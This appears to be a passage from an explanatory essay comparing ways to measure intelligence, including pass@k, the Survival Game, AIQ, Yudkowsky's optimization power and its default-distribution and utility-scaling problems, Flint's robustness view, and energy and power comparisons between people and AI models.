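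The two sides may disagree more about wording than about substance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving skills a model already has can let it solve new problems, because the chance of getting a long argument right is the product of the chances of getting each step right. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 tries, so 256 tries will almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the proof about once in 13 tries. Anyone measuring pass@256 would then conclude that the model had gained a new ability, although it had only become more reliable at kinds of steps it could already do.

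The evidence suggests that standard training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, adds a few new ones, and often loses at least as many. However, the models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters. The leading companies don't release the base versions of their best models, so outsiders can't repeat the test on them.

### How many failures come before a success

Pass@k fixes the number of attempts and counts the problems solved. Zhan and colleagues instead propose the Survival Game, in which a system keeps trying until it succeeds and its score is the number of failures before that. They imagine the members of a species entering a room one at a time to answer a question. Anyone who answers incorrectly vanishes, and the species passes if one member answers correctly. A species with fewer failures before that point counts as more intelligent.

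The criterion uses the average and variance of the failure count over many problems. A system is at the Limited Level if both are infinite, at the Capable Level if only the average is finite, and at the Autonomous Level if both are finite. To place a system, Zhan and colleagues look at how quickly large failure counts become rare. If the probability of *x* failures shrinks in proportion to 1/*x*^α, the system is Limited when α is 2 or less, Capable when α is above 2 and up to 3, and Autonomous when α is above 3. A failure count twice as large is a quarter as likely when α is 2 and an eighth as likely when α is 3.

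By this standard, model A is Autonomous because it fails 99 times on average before solving a problem. Model B is Limited because it never solves 60% of the problems, which makes its average number of failures infinite. A model that solved 99.9% of problems on the first attempt and never solved the rest would also be Limited. This classification may be reasonable for an agent that has to find every answer by itself, but it is strange for a system that people can help.

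Zhan and colleagues tested image, search and recommendation systems, along with language models of up to 72 billion parameters. On handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier was Limited, while a network designed for images came close to Autonomous. On harder tasks, nearly every system was Limited. The recommendation systems had an α below 1, and the largest language models approached the Capable Level on code. They extrapolated from the effect of model size to estimate that reaching the Autonomous Level would take about 30 more years of hardware progress for mathematics, law and code, and 70 years for general text. The general text model would need 10²⁶ parameters.

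Zhan and colleagues took each system's ranking of the possible answers and counted how many it placed above a reference answer, so no system actually retried anything. For language models, they usually did this word by word against human writing, so a model that preferred "big" where the author had written "large" was counted as failing once. They assume that this count is proportional to the true number of failures, but they haven't verified it. They also treat a count close to trying every answer as infinite by convention, although a digit classifier can be wrong at most nine times because there are only ten digits.

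The forecast has poorly predicted what models can do in mathematics. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, less than two years after the forecast came out.

Nobody has tested people on the Survival Game. A person with enough patience could play the original version if someone marked each attempt, although learning between attempts would again be a problem. The version with rankings wouldn't work, because a person can't rank every word in the language at each point in a sentence. Human authors would presumably also do badly at predicting each other's next word, which is a reason to doubt that such predictions measure their intelligence.

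### What share of a space of tasks it can handle

Coverage can also refer to kinds of task. Counting every conceivable task equally runs into the no-free-lunch theorems, and counting benchmarks equally rewards a system for passing ten versions of the same test. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, instead arrange tasks in a geometric space. (Their AIQ shares its initials with Legg and Veness's measure, but works differently.)

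Each task, or "domain", is a point in the space. Its distance from the origin is its complexity, which Pereyda and Holder estimate by training many neural networks of different sizes and finding the smallest that reaches each level of performance. The distance between two domains is their dissimilarity. To estimate it, Pereyda and Holder train a system on mixtures of the two, from all of one to all of the other, and compare its performance with a straight line between its scores on each alone. The further the results are from the line, the less similar they consider the domains.

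An agent's score on each domain, from 0 to 1, then determines how far that domain's point moves toward the origin. AIQ is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the origin and all the resulting points.

For example, suppose two unrelated domains lie at right angles, at distances of 4 and 3 from the origin. A perfect agent covers a triangle with an area of 6. An agent that scores 50% on both covers an area of 1.5. One that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second covers no area, even though its average is also 50%. AIQ therefore rewards breadth much more than an average does, perhaps too much. With ten independent domains, an agent that scored 0% on one would cover no volume, even with perfect scores on the other nine.

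Pereyda and Holder's main test suite consists of four sets of small images and two versions of CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The distances between domains were mostly sensible, with the two CartPole versions close together, but the six domains covered only about two dimensions of the space. On a set of variations of the three-dimensional CartPole, single-layer networks had respectable average scores but an AIQ of almost zero, which Pereyda and Holder attributed to success on easy or similar variations. They also compared five systems on three of the variations. The system with the lowest average ranked higher under AIQ, but three variations of one game are too narrow to test generality well.

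The method still depends on which domains someone includes, and the distances depend on the systems used to measure them. AIQ is a volume, so converting it to a share of all possible tasks would require knowing the size of the whole space. Pereyda and Holder don't know how many dimensions the space has or how complex the tasks in each dimension can get.

Neither people nor language models have taken the AIQ test. People could in principle, since it only requires a score between 0 and 1 on each domain, under the same conditions as the machine. Finding a map that is fair to both people and machines is harder, because the current one reflects how neural networks learn. It could place two tasks close together even if people need different abilities for them.

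## Intelligence as steering outcomes

Optimization power measures how far an agent pushes events toward the outcomes it prefers. Unlike coverage, it depends only on the final outcome. A locksmith who opens a safe on the first try and a machine that runs through every combination get the same score, because both leave the safe open.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, introduced the idea with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost every way of arranging them would not produce a car. Even among vehicles, most rearrangements of the parts would be worse for a driver. The designers had to find one of a tiny fraction of possible designs, and Yudkowsky proposed measuring their optimization power by how small that fraction was.

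### The calculation

The calculation starts with the agent's preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better by the agent's own standards. It also needs a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent did not act, or acted at random. The next step is to add up the default probabilities of all the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. If *x* is the achieved outcome and *y* is an outcome drawn from the default distribution, the optimization power in bits is

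$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(y \succeq x)$$

where ⪰ means "is at least as good as". The score rises by one bit each time the probability halves.

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the default probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits.

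The simplest version of Yudkowsky's measure counts every possible outcome equally. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) pointed out that anyone can pad the list of outcomes with a huge number of ways for the laws of physics to break, all of them worse than what happened. Anything that leaves physics intact then scores as an extremely strong optimizer. Weighting outcomes by their default probabilities solves the problem, because impossible outcomes add nothing to the total.

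Bits from independent problems add up. If an agent hits a target with a default probability of 1/4 on one problem and 1/8 on another, the default chance of doing that well on both is 1/32, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. A chess program that plays twice as many games scores about twice as many bits without being any better at chess, so a fair comparison between players needs to use the average number of bits per game.

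An agent that does nothing still averages above zero, because it sometimes gets lucky and no outcome has a negative score. With eight equally likely outcomes, its average is about 1.09 bits.

### Inferring goals and power from behavior

An observer rarely knows an agent's preferences in advance. Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer the preferences, using those to estimate the agent's power, and then testing both by predicting what happens next. Someone who knows nothing about chess could watch a player's games, notice that they usually end with the opponent's king trapped, and conclude that this is what the player wants. The observer could then estimate the player's power from the strength of the opponents and test both conclusions by predicting the outcome of the next game.

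Inferring goals from behavior is risky because any behavior fits some goal. If a coin lands in a random-looking sequence over 30 flips, one could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky rules this out with a version of Occam's razor called minimum message length. Attributing a goal is justified only if a message that states the agent's goal and power, and uses them to describe the events, is shorter than one that describes the events directly. Writing down 30 flips takes 30 bits, but so does naming the sequence as the goal, so assuming a mind doesn't shorten the message.

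Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), argues that describing something by its goals should do more than save space. Such a description is useful when the steps are hard to predict but the result is not. A person playing against Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can be fairly sure that it will win. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as well. With billiard balls, there is usually no way to predict where they will stop without working through the collisions. Whether goals are useful also depends on the observer, since a mind powerful enough to simulate a human brain could predict people without mentioning their goals.

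An observer can sometimes recognize optimization without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible superconductors that work at high temperatures. The cables would carry electricity extremely well, whatever the aliens used it for. In other cases, the method can't produce a score because there is no consistent ordering to calculate it from. In evolution, for example, gene variant A can beat B, which beats C, which beats A.

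A high score is also only indirect evidence that something was aiming at the outcome. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up compared the measure to a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. To decide whether an optimizer is present, one also needs to know how likely the result would be if there were one. If every plausible optimizer would exert at least 100 bits of optimization, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against all of them.

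MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the test of prediction into a formula. In their example, a mouse is in a maze with cheese on the left or the right. For each level of success the mouse could have, they construct the behavior that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They then select the one that best predicts the mouse's actual choices and measure how much better it predicts them than random guessing does. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the cheese's location predicts its choices equally well, so a high goal-directedness score does not imply success.

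*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) replies that no such measure can be objective, because the result depends on how the observer models the agent and describes its goal. One of its examples is a maze with no cheese, where no strategy is better than wandering at random. The example is a weak objection, since the formula gives every mouse in that maze a score of zero, which is correct because knowing the goal doesn't help an observer predict where the mouse will go.

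Their point about how finely to describe a goal is stronger, and it applies to optimization power too. A tennis player who wins by a wide margin might have wanted only to win, or to win by that much. If the default probability is 1/2 for any win and 1/16 for a win by that margin, the player exerted 1 bit of optimization power under the first goal and 4 bits under the second. Watching more matches might show which goal the player had, for example if the player stops trying so hard once far ahead.

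### The default distribution

The most serious difficulty is deciding what would have happened without the agent. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot exerts 11 bits of optimisation. If the owner had an even chance of tidying it anyway, the same work would count as 1 bit.

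Another commenter imagines two buttons. One produces the best possible world for whoever presses it, and the other produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort and skill, but the scores can differ enormously. Suppose that, if nobody presses anything, the chance of a perfect world is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and the chance of a taco or something better is 1 in 8. Pressing the first button then scores 100 bits, and pressing the second scores 3. If the default is instead that someone presses one of the buttons at random, the perfect world scores 1 bit and the taco 0.

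Under the second default, an agent gets credit only for choosing well among the available actions, while under the first it also gets credit for having such a button within reach. Whether the measure confuses intelligence with wealth or power is a separate dispute. The commenter adds that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution can reflect this difference only if someone has already worked out how hard things are in each place, which is close to what the measure was supposed to show.

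The number of bad alternatives also affects the score. A program that has to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can will print 0. If its printer handles ten digits and every number is equally likely by default, that answer scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores about 66 bits, though the problem is no harder.

Some rankings stay the same when the default changes. Suppose a person gets 8 questions right on a ten-question test with four options per question, and a model gets all 10. If the default is random guessing, the person scores 11.2 bits and the model 20. If the default is a student who has a 75% chance on each question, the scores drop to 0.9 and 4.2. The model stays ahead because a better outcome can never score lower than a worse one when both agents share the same preferences and default. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the default, and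 the order can also change when results vary from one attempt to the next.

People also choose defaults without noticing. Yudkowsky argues that a solution seems unimpressive when it is obvious to the person judging it, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. The judge is in effect using ordinary human thought as the default. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people said AI had made no progress, since a machine that does worse than the obvious solution seems to have no intelligence.

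One objection is that a default distribution describes somebody's beliefs, whereas a robot's power ought to be a fact about the robot. An observer who knew everything would be certain that the room would end up tidy. A reply in the same discussion is that the default concerns the room without the robot, and learning more about that can raise the score as easily as lower it. Instead of imagining the alternative, an experimenter can set up the same messy room with and without the robot. This works well for rooms and benchmarks, but nobody can rerun 2026 without Claude to see whether a mathematician would have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

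Yudkowsky accepts that the measure can't be calculated exactly for most real problems and treats it as an ideal for other methods to approximate. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects that such a definition can't help anyone identify the pace of AI development. This objection is fair if nobody specifies the default, but specifying one is easy for a small, well-defined task such as the multiple-choice test.

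### From rankings to utilities

A preference ordering doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose four people are trapped and a rescue can save none, three or all four of them, with equal default probabilities. Team A always saves three. Team B saves all four half the time and nobody the other half. Team B saves fewer people on average, two rather than three, but its average score is 0.79 bits and team A's is 0.58. If the default probabilities were 90% for saving nobody and 5% for each of the other outcomes, team A would score higher, with 3.3 bits to team B's average of 2.2.

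One remedy is to use a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the agent chooses between gambles by their expected (average) utility. The zero and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any of the agent's choices, so it shouldn't change a sensible measure of optimization either.

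Several attempts fail this test or a similar one. Alex Altair's tentative 2012 proposal, adapted to this setting, divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility. If utility is the number of people saved, the default average is 2.33, so team A's gain of 0.67 gives a score of 0.29. Adding 10 to every utility lowers the score to 0.05, although nothing about the rescue has changed.

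MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome instead. Their version uses the fraction of the default expected utility, above that minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the rescue, that fraction is 4/7 for saving all four, which gives a score of 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome that has a utility of −1,000 but no chance of happening raises that score to 1.58 bits.

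They write that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. But their formula moves the score toward Yudkowsky's original value, as it does here, because the differences between the real outcomes become negligible compared with the imaginary disaster. Either way, an impossible outcome should not affect the score.

### Utility as description length

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) seems to offer a natural unit. It relies on a basic idea from information theory, that messages are shorter on average if common things get short codes. Morse code, for instance, uses a single dot for E and four symbols for Q. The best code for a given set of probabilities uses −log₂ *P*(*x*) bits to describe a state *x*.

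Wentworth imagines a code designed for a world in which there is probably a house on a certain plot. A finished house has a short description in this code and a pile of lumber has a long one, so builders who turn the lumber into a house shorten the description of the world. Any utility function *u* over a finite set of states has a matching code of this kind. Give each state the probability

$$P(x) = \frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z}$$

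where α is any positive number and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of *x* is then log₂ *Z* − α*u*(*x*) bits long. Higher utility means a shorter description, and an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the expected length of the description.

The equivalence is exact, but α can take any value. In the rescue, with α set to 1, the descriptions of saving none, three and four people are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long, so saving all four instead of nobody gains 4 bits. With α set to 2, the same improvement gains 8 bits, even though both codes represent the same preferences. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that the bits are just units of utility, and that rescaling the utilities also rescales the supposed optimization power.

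One commenter suggested that real systems might have a natural scale, because they choose better options more often without always choosing the best. The mouse formula does something somewhat similar by fitting the scale to the mouse's behavior, so doubling all the utilities halves the fitted scale and leaves the score unchanged. However, the score then measures how well the mouse's goal predicts its behavior rather than how good an outcome it secures.

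How far a task shrinks the set of possible states may also have little to do with how hard it is. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes ten heavy rocks and a wall with a ten-by-ten grid of cubby-holes. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. With one rock to a hole and every arrangement equally likely, either result counts as about 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth replied that lifting matters because it uses energy that could have improved something else, so the calculation should include the rest of the world. This may well be right in principle, but the calculation would then have to cover everything that anybody might have done with the energy.

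### Six conditions and what they leave

In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed what they wanted from a measure that uses utilities. The score depends on the default distribution, the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and the utility function. They set six formal conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump (continuity).
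- Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher (strict monotonicity).
- The score of an action is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities (convex-linearity).

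Yudkowsky's measure meets the two conditions on rescaling and the one on averages, but fails the other three. It violates strict monotonicity, as the rescue teams example shows, and it violates the condition on zero because it gives an idle agent 1.09 bits. It also jumps when an outcome's utility rises just enough to tie with that of the achieved outcome, because the tied outcome then counts as "at least as good".

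The six conditions are compatible with each other, but they conflict with a seventh, informal condition that the measure be "interesting and not weird". For MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, this rules out a measure that merely repeats expected utility. They proved that any measure meeting the first six conditions more or less repeats expected utility.

The argument begins with the condition on averages, which gives each outcome a score and makes an action's score the expected value of those scores. By strict monotonicity, ranking actions by expected score must give the same order as ranking them by expected utility. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the scores equal the utilities, apart from a choice of zero and unit. The condition on zero sets the average default score to 0, so only the unit remains open. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow that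 a cleverly chosen unit might still produce something interesting, but call their theorem "moderately strong evidence" against that possibility.

A suggestion in the comments on their earlier post comes fairly close. It measures the gain in expected utility in standard deviations of the default distribution, much like an IQ score. This meets all six conditions as long as utility varies under the default distribution, and adding an impossible outcome has no effect. The measure is still expected utility in a particular unit and is no longer related to bits, but it might be good enough for comparing a person and a machine on the same task.

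Scott Garrabrant, who also works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the condition on averages. His proposal starts from how much an action disturbs the world, whether for better or worse. The score is the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the action did:

$$\min_{p'} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]$$

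Here *p* is the default distribution, *p*ₐ is the distribution that the action produces, and *p*′ ranges over all possible distributions. *D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. An agent that changes the world drastically for a small gain scores low, because a much smaller change would have produced the same gain. If an action lowers expected utility, a similar formula gives it a negative score.

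Suppose a room has a 1/4 chance of being tidy by default. A robot that raises the chance to 3/4 scores 0.79 bits. Someone who flips a coin to decide whether to switch the robot on raises the chance to 1/2, which scores 0.19 bits. That is less than half the robot's score, whereas the condition on averages requires exactly half.

The formula also gives an infinite score to a robot that is certain to tidy the room, no matter how likely the room was to be tidy without it. Swapping *p* and *p*′ in the divergence fixes this and gives 2 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's measure.

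A more basic objection concerns strict monotonicity, which Garrabrant's proposal keeps. A commenter compares taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. Under strict monotonicity, the job must score higher if it pays more, even though the robbery may be harder to pull off. One reply is that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. They disagree about whether the measure should reflect how desirable a result is or how difficult it was to get, and no formula can settle that.

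### Optimization as robust movement toward a target

Alex Flint approached the subject from physics in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. This definition doesn't involve how improbable the outcome was.

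One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess and repeatedly improving it. If someone changes the current guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421. Similarly, a construction crew with materials and a blueprint will replace a wall that disappears. Billiard balls and satellites don't recover from disturbances in this way. Moving one ball in the middle of a shot usually changes where the balls come to rest, and a nudged satellite continues in a new orbit.

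Flint's definition treats luck differently from Yudkowsky's. Winning a lottery at odds of one in a million scores about 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Flint's definition doesn't count the win as optimization, because buying a ticket creates no tendency to win, and a slightly different draw would have made the same person lose. Averaging Yudkowsky's score over many draws would also remove most of the luck, but that requires knowing how often the ticket would have won.

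Flint also doesn't have to separate an agent from the world it acts on. The AI researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps in water molecules that might otherwise leave. Flint says the cap doesn't qualify because the molecules start in the target states and wouldn't tend to return if they got out. Filan also asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

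As a result, the definition is broad enough to include a tree, which can grow back after someone cuts it down at the trunk, and even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. He also considers how easily a small change can give a system a new target, which he calls retargetability. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells could send the ball to a different place, but a microscopic change to the valley generally would not.

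Researchers have not agreed on terms for these properties. Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, defines "optimization power" in its guide *Optimization* as optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Dovetail treats robustness and retargetability as separate measures of strength.

Robustness has no single scale. Flint proposes counting the dimensions along which a system can tolerate disturbance and asking how large a disturbance it can absorb in each. A self-driving car may still reach its destination after someone moves it to another street, but not after someone alters a critical part of its computer's memory. A human driver has no computer memory to alter but can fall asleep at the wheel. Each can recover from disturbances that would stop the other, so which driver is more robust depends on which disturbances we decide matter most.

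## Whether coverage or steering captures what matters

Coverage and steering can rank the same two systems differently. Suppose the safe that the locksmith and the machine both opened has a million combinations. Both score about 20 bits of optimization power, but pass@1 is high for the locksmith, who finds the combination by listening to the dial, and one in a million for the machine, which tries the combinations in turn.

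### The argument for judging by outcomes

The argument for steering assumes that a mind affects others only through what it brings about. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely on this assumption in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that does world-class research thousands of times faster than the best human scientists. People could still deny that it was truly intelligent, but its effect on the world would be just as large.

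The second premise is that we can compare outcomes even between minds that work in completely different ways. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare minds to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common on the inside, but all turn energy into motion. Measures of the inner search don't carry over so easily. A count of positions examined makes sense for a chess program, but it has no obvious equivalent for the stock market, which also does some of what a mind does. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about IQ in his 2008 blog post *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, where he imagined the Wright brothers trying to build an airplane using a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon.

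If both premises hold, the inner search doesn't matter, and a measure of intelligence should look only at outcomes.

That conclusion is reasonable for outcomes that have already happened. But people usually measure intelligence to predict how a system will do on its next task, and that can depend heavily on how it searches. At one try per second, the machine needs at most 12 days to open the safe. If the next safe has twice as many dials, and therefore a trillion combinations, the machine could need almost 32,000 years, while the locksmith might need only twice as long as before. Their results on the first safe were identical, so predicting this difference would have required looking at how they searched.

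### Tries, difficulty and luck

Supporters of search measures object that results alone don't show how many tries a system needed. A blind guesser with a million tries will often hit a one-in-a-million target, so persistence alone can account for about 20 bits. One correction is to change the default distribution to whatever random guessing would achieve with the same number of tries. When the target is small, *k* tries make a random success about *k* times as likely, so the correction subtracts roughly log₂ *k* bits. The locksmith used one try and keeps all 20 bits, while the machine's score falls to zero because its million different tries were certain to open the safe. The correction brings steering much closer to coverage, but it works only where someone can count the tries.

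A result may also not show how difficult the problem was, as with the rocks in the cubby-holes. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* compares writing out 10 million bits so that no two neighboring bits are the same with writing out 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two sequences solve the first task, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more solve the second, so a solution scores less, even though writing a good song is much harder than producing alternating bits, which takes only a few lines of code.

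Yudkowsky replied that the alternating bits seem easy because people immediately see the short program that generates them. A searcher who could only submit random sequences and be told "yes" or "no" would find them harder than the song. The commenter answered that the alternating bits would become easy again if the searcher were told how close each sequence was. How hard a problem is therefore depends on what the searcher already knows and what feedback it gets. Yudkowsky accepts that some spaces are easier to search than others, and suggests measuring this separately by how hard it is to find a method that searches them well.

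Luck is easier to deal with. A lottery winner scores highly on optimization power, but coverage correctly shows that the winner had the same chance per ticket as everyone else. MacDermott and colleagues describe their goal-directedness formula as measuring how likely a performance is to be an accident. It gives the winner a score of zero, because the winner's way of picking numbers does no better on average than picking at random.

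The same problem arises in the mathematics of power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) measures an agent's power by how well it could achieve a range of goals if it always acted in the best possible way. This measure oddly implies that everyone has the power to win the lottery, because some way of acting always includes buying the winning ticket. To fix this, the paper replaces the best possible way of acting with the best one the agent knows about, so a ticket buyer gains power only by learning something useful about the draw.

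Wide coverage doesn't always demonstrate intelligence. A person who buys every possible lottery ticket covers every possible draw and is certain to win, but has shown only that they can afford the tickets.

### Natural selection as a test case

Natural selection does very well when judged by outcomes. It has produced butterflies, and engineers still can't build a self-replicating machine of that size. It has also had 3.85 billion years and about 10⁴⁴ experiments, by Yudkowsky's estimate.

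The correction for random guessing would subtract only about 146 bits for natural selection's 10⁴⁴ tries. Producing a working butterfly from random strings of DNA would surely take far more tries than that, so natural selection is much better than blind search, because it keeps the changes that work and builds on them.

It does so very slowly, however. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, works out how slowly with two standard approximations from population genetics. Suppose carriers of a new mutation have 1 + *s* times as many children as everyone else, in a population of *N*. Then

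$$P(\text{the mutation spreads to everyone}) \approx 2s, \qquad \text{generations needed} \approx \frac{2 \ln N}{s}$$

A 3% advantage is large for a mutation, but a mutation with that advantage still dies out 94% of the time. When it does spread through a population of 100,000, it takes about 768 generations, or around 19,000 years for humans at 25 years per generation.

Evolution takes even longer to produce designs with several parts that depend on each other. Suppose a second mutation gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have the first. While only 1% of the population has the first mutation, the second gives an average advantage of 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because people can plan one part in anticipation of another.

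Yudkowsky thinks human engineers with the same time and the same number of experiments would far surpass biology. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible given how much people have built in the few centuries since modern science began. One commenter replied that blind trial and error may still be worthwhile if each trial takes little enough time and effort, as it can on a fast computer. So whether natural selection's method is bad depends partly on how much each trial takes.

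### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Since 2008, Yudkowsky has defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", of which optimization power is only one part. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) builds up this definition in three steps. The first is optimization power, which Deep Blue has on a chessboard. The second is breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue lacks this breadth, but natural selection has it, since it shaped both the bee and the beaver. The third is efficiency, and natural selection is far less efficient than human engineers.

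The definition handles most of the awkward cases sensibly. The exhaustive machine is neither broad nor efficient, and the lottery winner has no method that would work again. But the definition doesn't specify how to count domains, so it leaves open the question of weights that Legg and Hutter tried to settle with their formula.

Efficiency is even harder to measure. Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, but in *Economic Definition of Intelligence* he conceded that this was naive. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second is probably the better design, because an 80-bit outcome is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one and took only twice as many operations to find.

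Division also lowers a system's score when it thinks for longer. Yudkowsky notes that a chess program needs exponentially more computing power to improve its rating steadily. Suppose a program reaches 20 bits after one second and gains one more bit each time its thinking time doubles. It scores 20 bits per second if it stops after one second but 10.5 if it runs for two, so its measured intelligence almost halves even though its answer has improved.

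Yudkowsky's fallback was to rank minds only when they have the same resources. The one that gets better results is more intelligent, and if their resources differ there may be no answer. The economist Robin Hanson favored a production function, which describes how much output each combination of inputs yields. Yudkowsky replied that working out the extra output from one more unit of input is still a kind of division. That is true, but a whole curve shows how a mind's results change with its resources, which a single ratio can't. As one commenter pointed out, the 40-bit mind might do better or worse than the other if it also had two trillion operations, and some minds can't use extra resources at all.

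### Pricing a brain and a data center

Even a curve needs a unit for its inputs. For two programs on identical computers, that unit can be the number of operations. But a person and an AI model use different kinds of resources, so someone has to decide which ones count and how to convert between them.

In February 2026, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about the electricity that AI consumes. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said it "also takes a lot of energy to train a human". He counted about 20 years of life, all the food eaten in that time, and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He argued that the fair comparison is between the energy a person uses to answer a question and the energy a trained model uses, and that AI has probably caught up by that measure.

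In June 2025 Altman put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so the same energy would power it for about a minute. But a brain can't work without a body. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses nearly 100 watts, so 0.34 watt-hours would power the whole person for about 13 seconds. Someone who takes half a minute to answer a question therefore uses less energy than the model if we count only the brain, but more if we count the whole body.

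Including a person's upbringing adds twenty years of food, which at that rate comes to about 17 megawatt-hours, enough for 50 million queries. The energy used to train a model can be divided among everyone who uses it, while an education mostly benefits the work of one person. Counting the energy used over human evolution seems less fair, because models learn from text that people wrote, so the same energy should also count toward the model.

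Altman has an obvious interest in the answer, and his figure is older than GPT-5. A model that works on a task for hours also uses far more energy than one that answers a short question. Still, his distinction between the energy used to train a model and the energy used to run it is a good one, and a comparison should state which it includes.

Market prices would put everything in the same unit, and an employer choosing between a person and a model would reasonably use them. Yudkowsky objects that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds". If the traders judge value badly, the prices will be wrong. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to the mind being measured. If electricity became twice as expensive, a model would look less efficient, although it would do the same work with the same number of operations.

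### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

In May 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into a different problem when he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person who had asked him for the definition then asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) accepts the criticism and adds that by such a definition "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived".

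Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump, for example, can do a great deal because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel also argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy give a misleading picture because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning.

Wealth works in much the same way. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* points out that a rich person's power depends on bank accounts and companies that respond to particular passwords, fingerprints and identity documents. A house that a rich person orders is just as improbable an outcome as one they built themselves, but most of the skill came from the architect and the builders.

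One reply is to compare people with the same resources. A commenter on Patel's essay asks whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because charisma, ambition and a taste for risk also matter. Judging Stalin's intelligence this way would mean asking how well other people would have done in his position.

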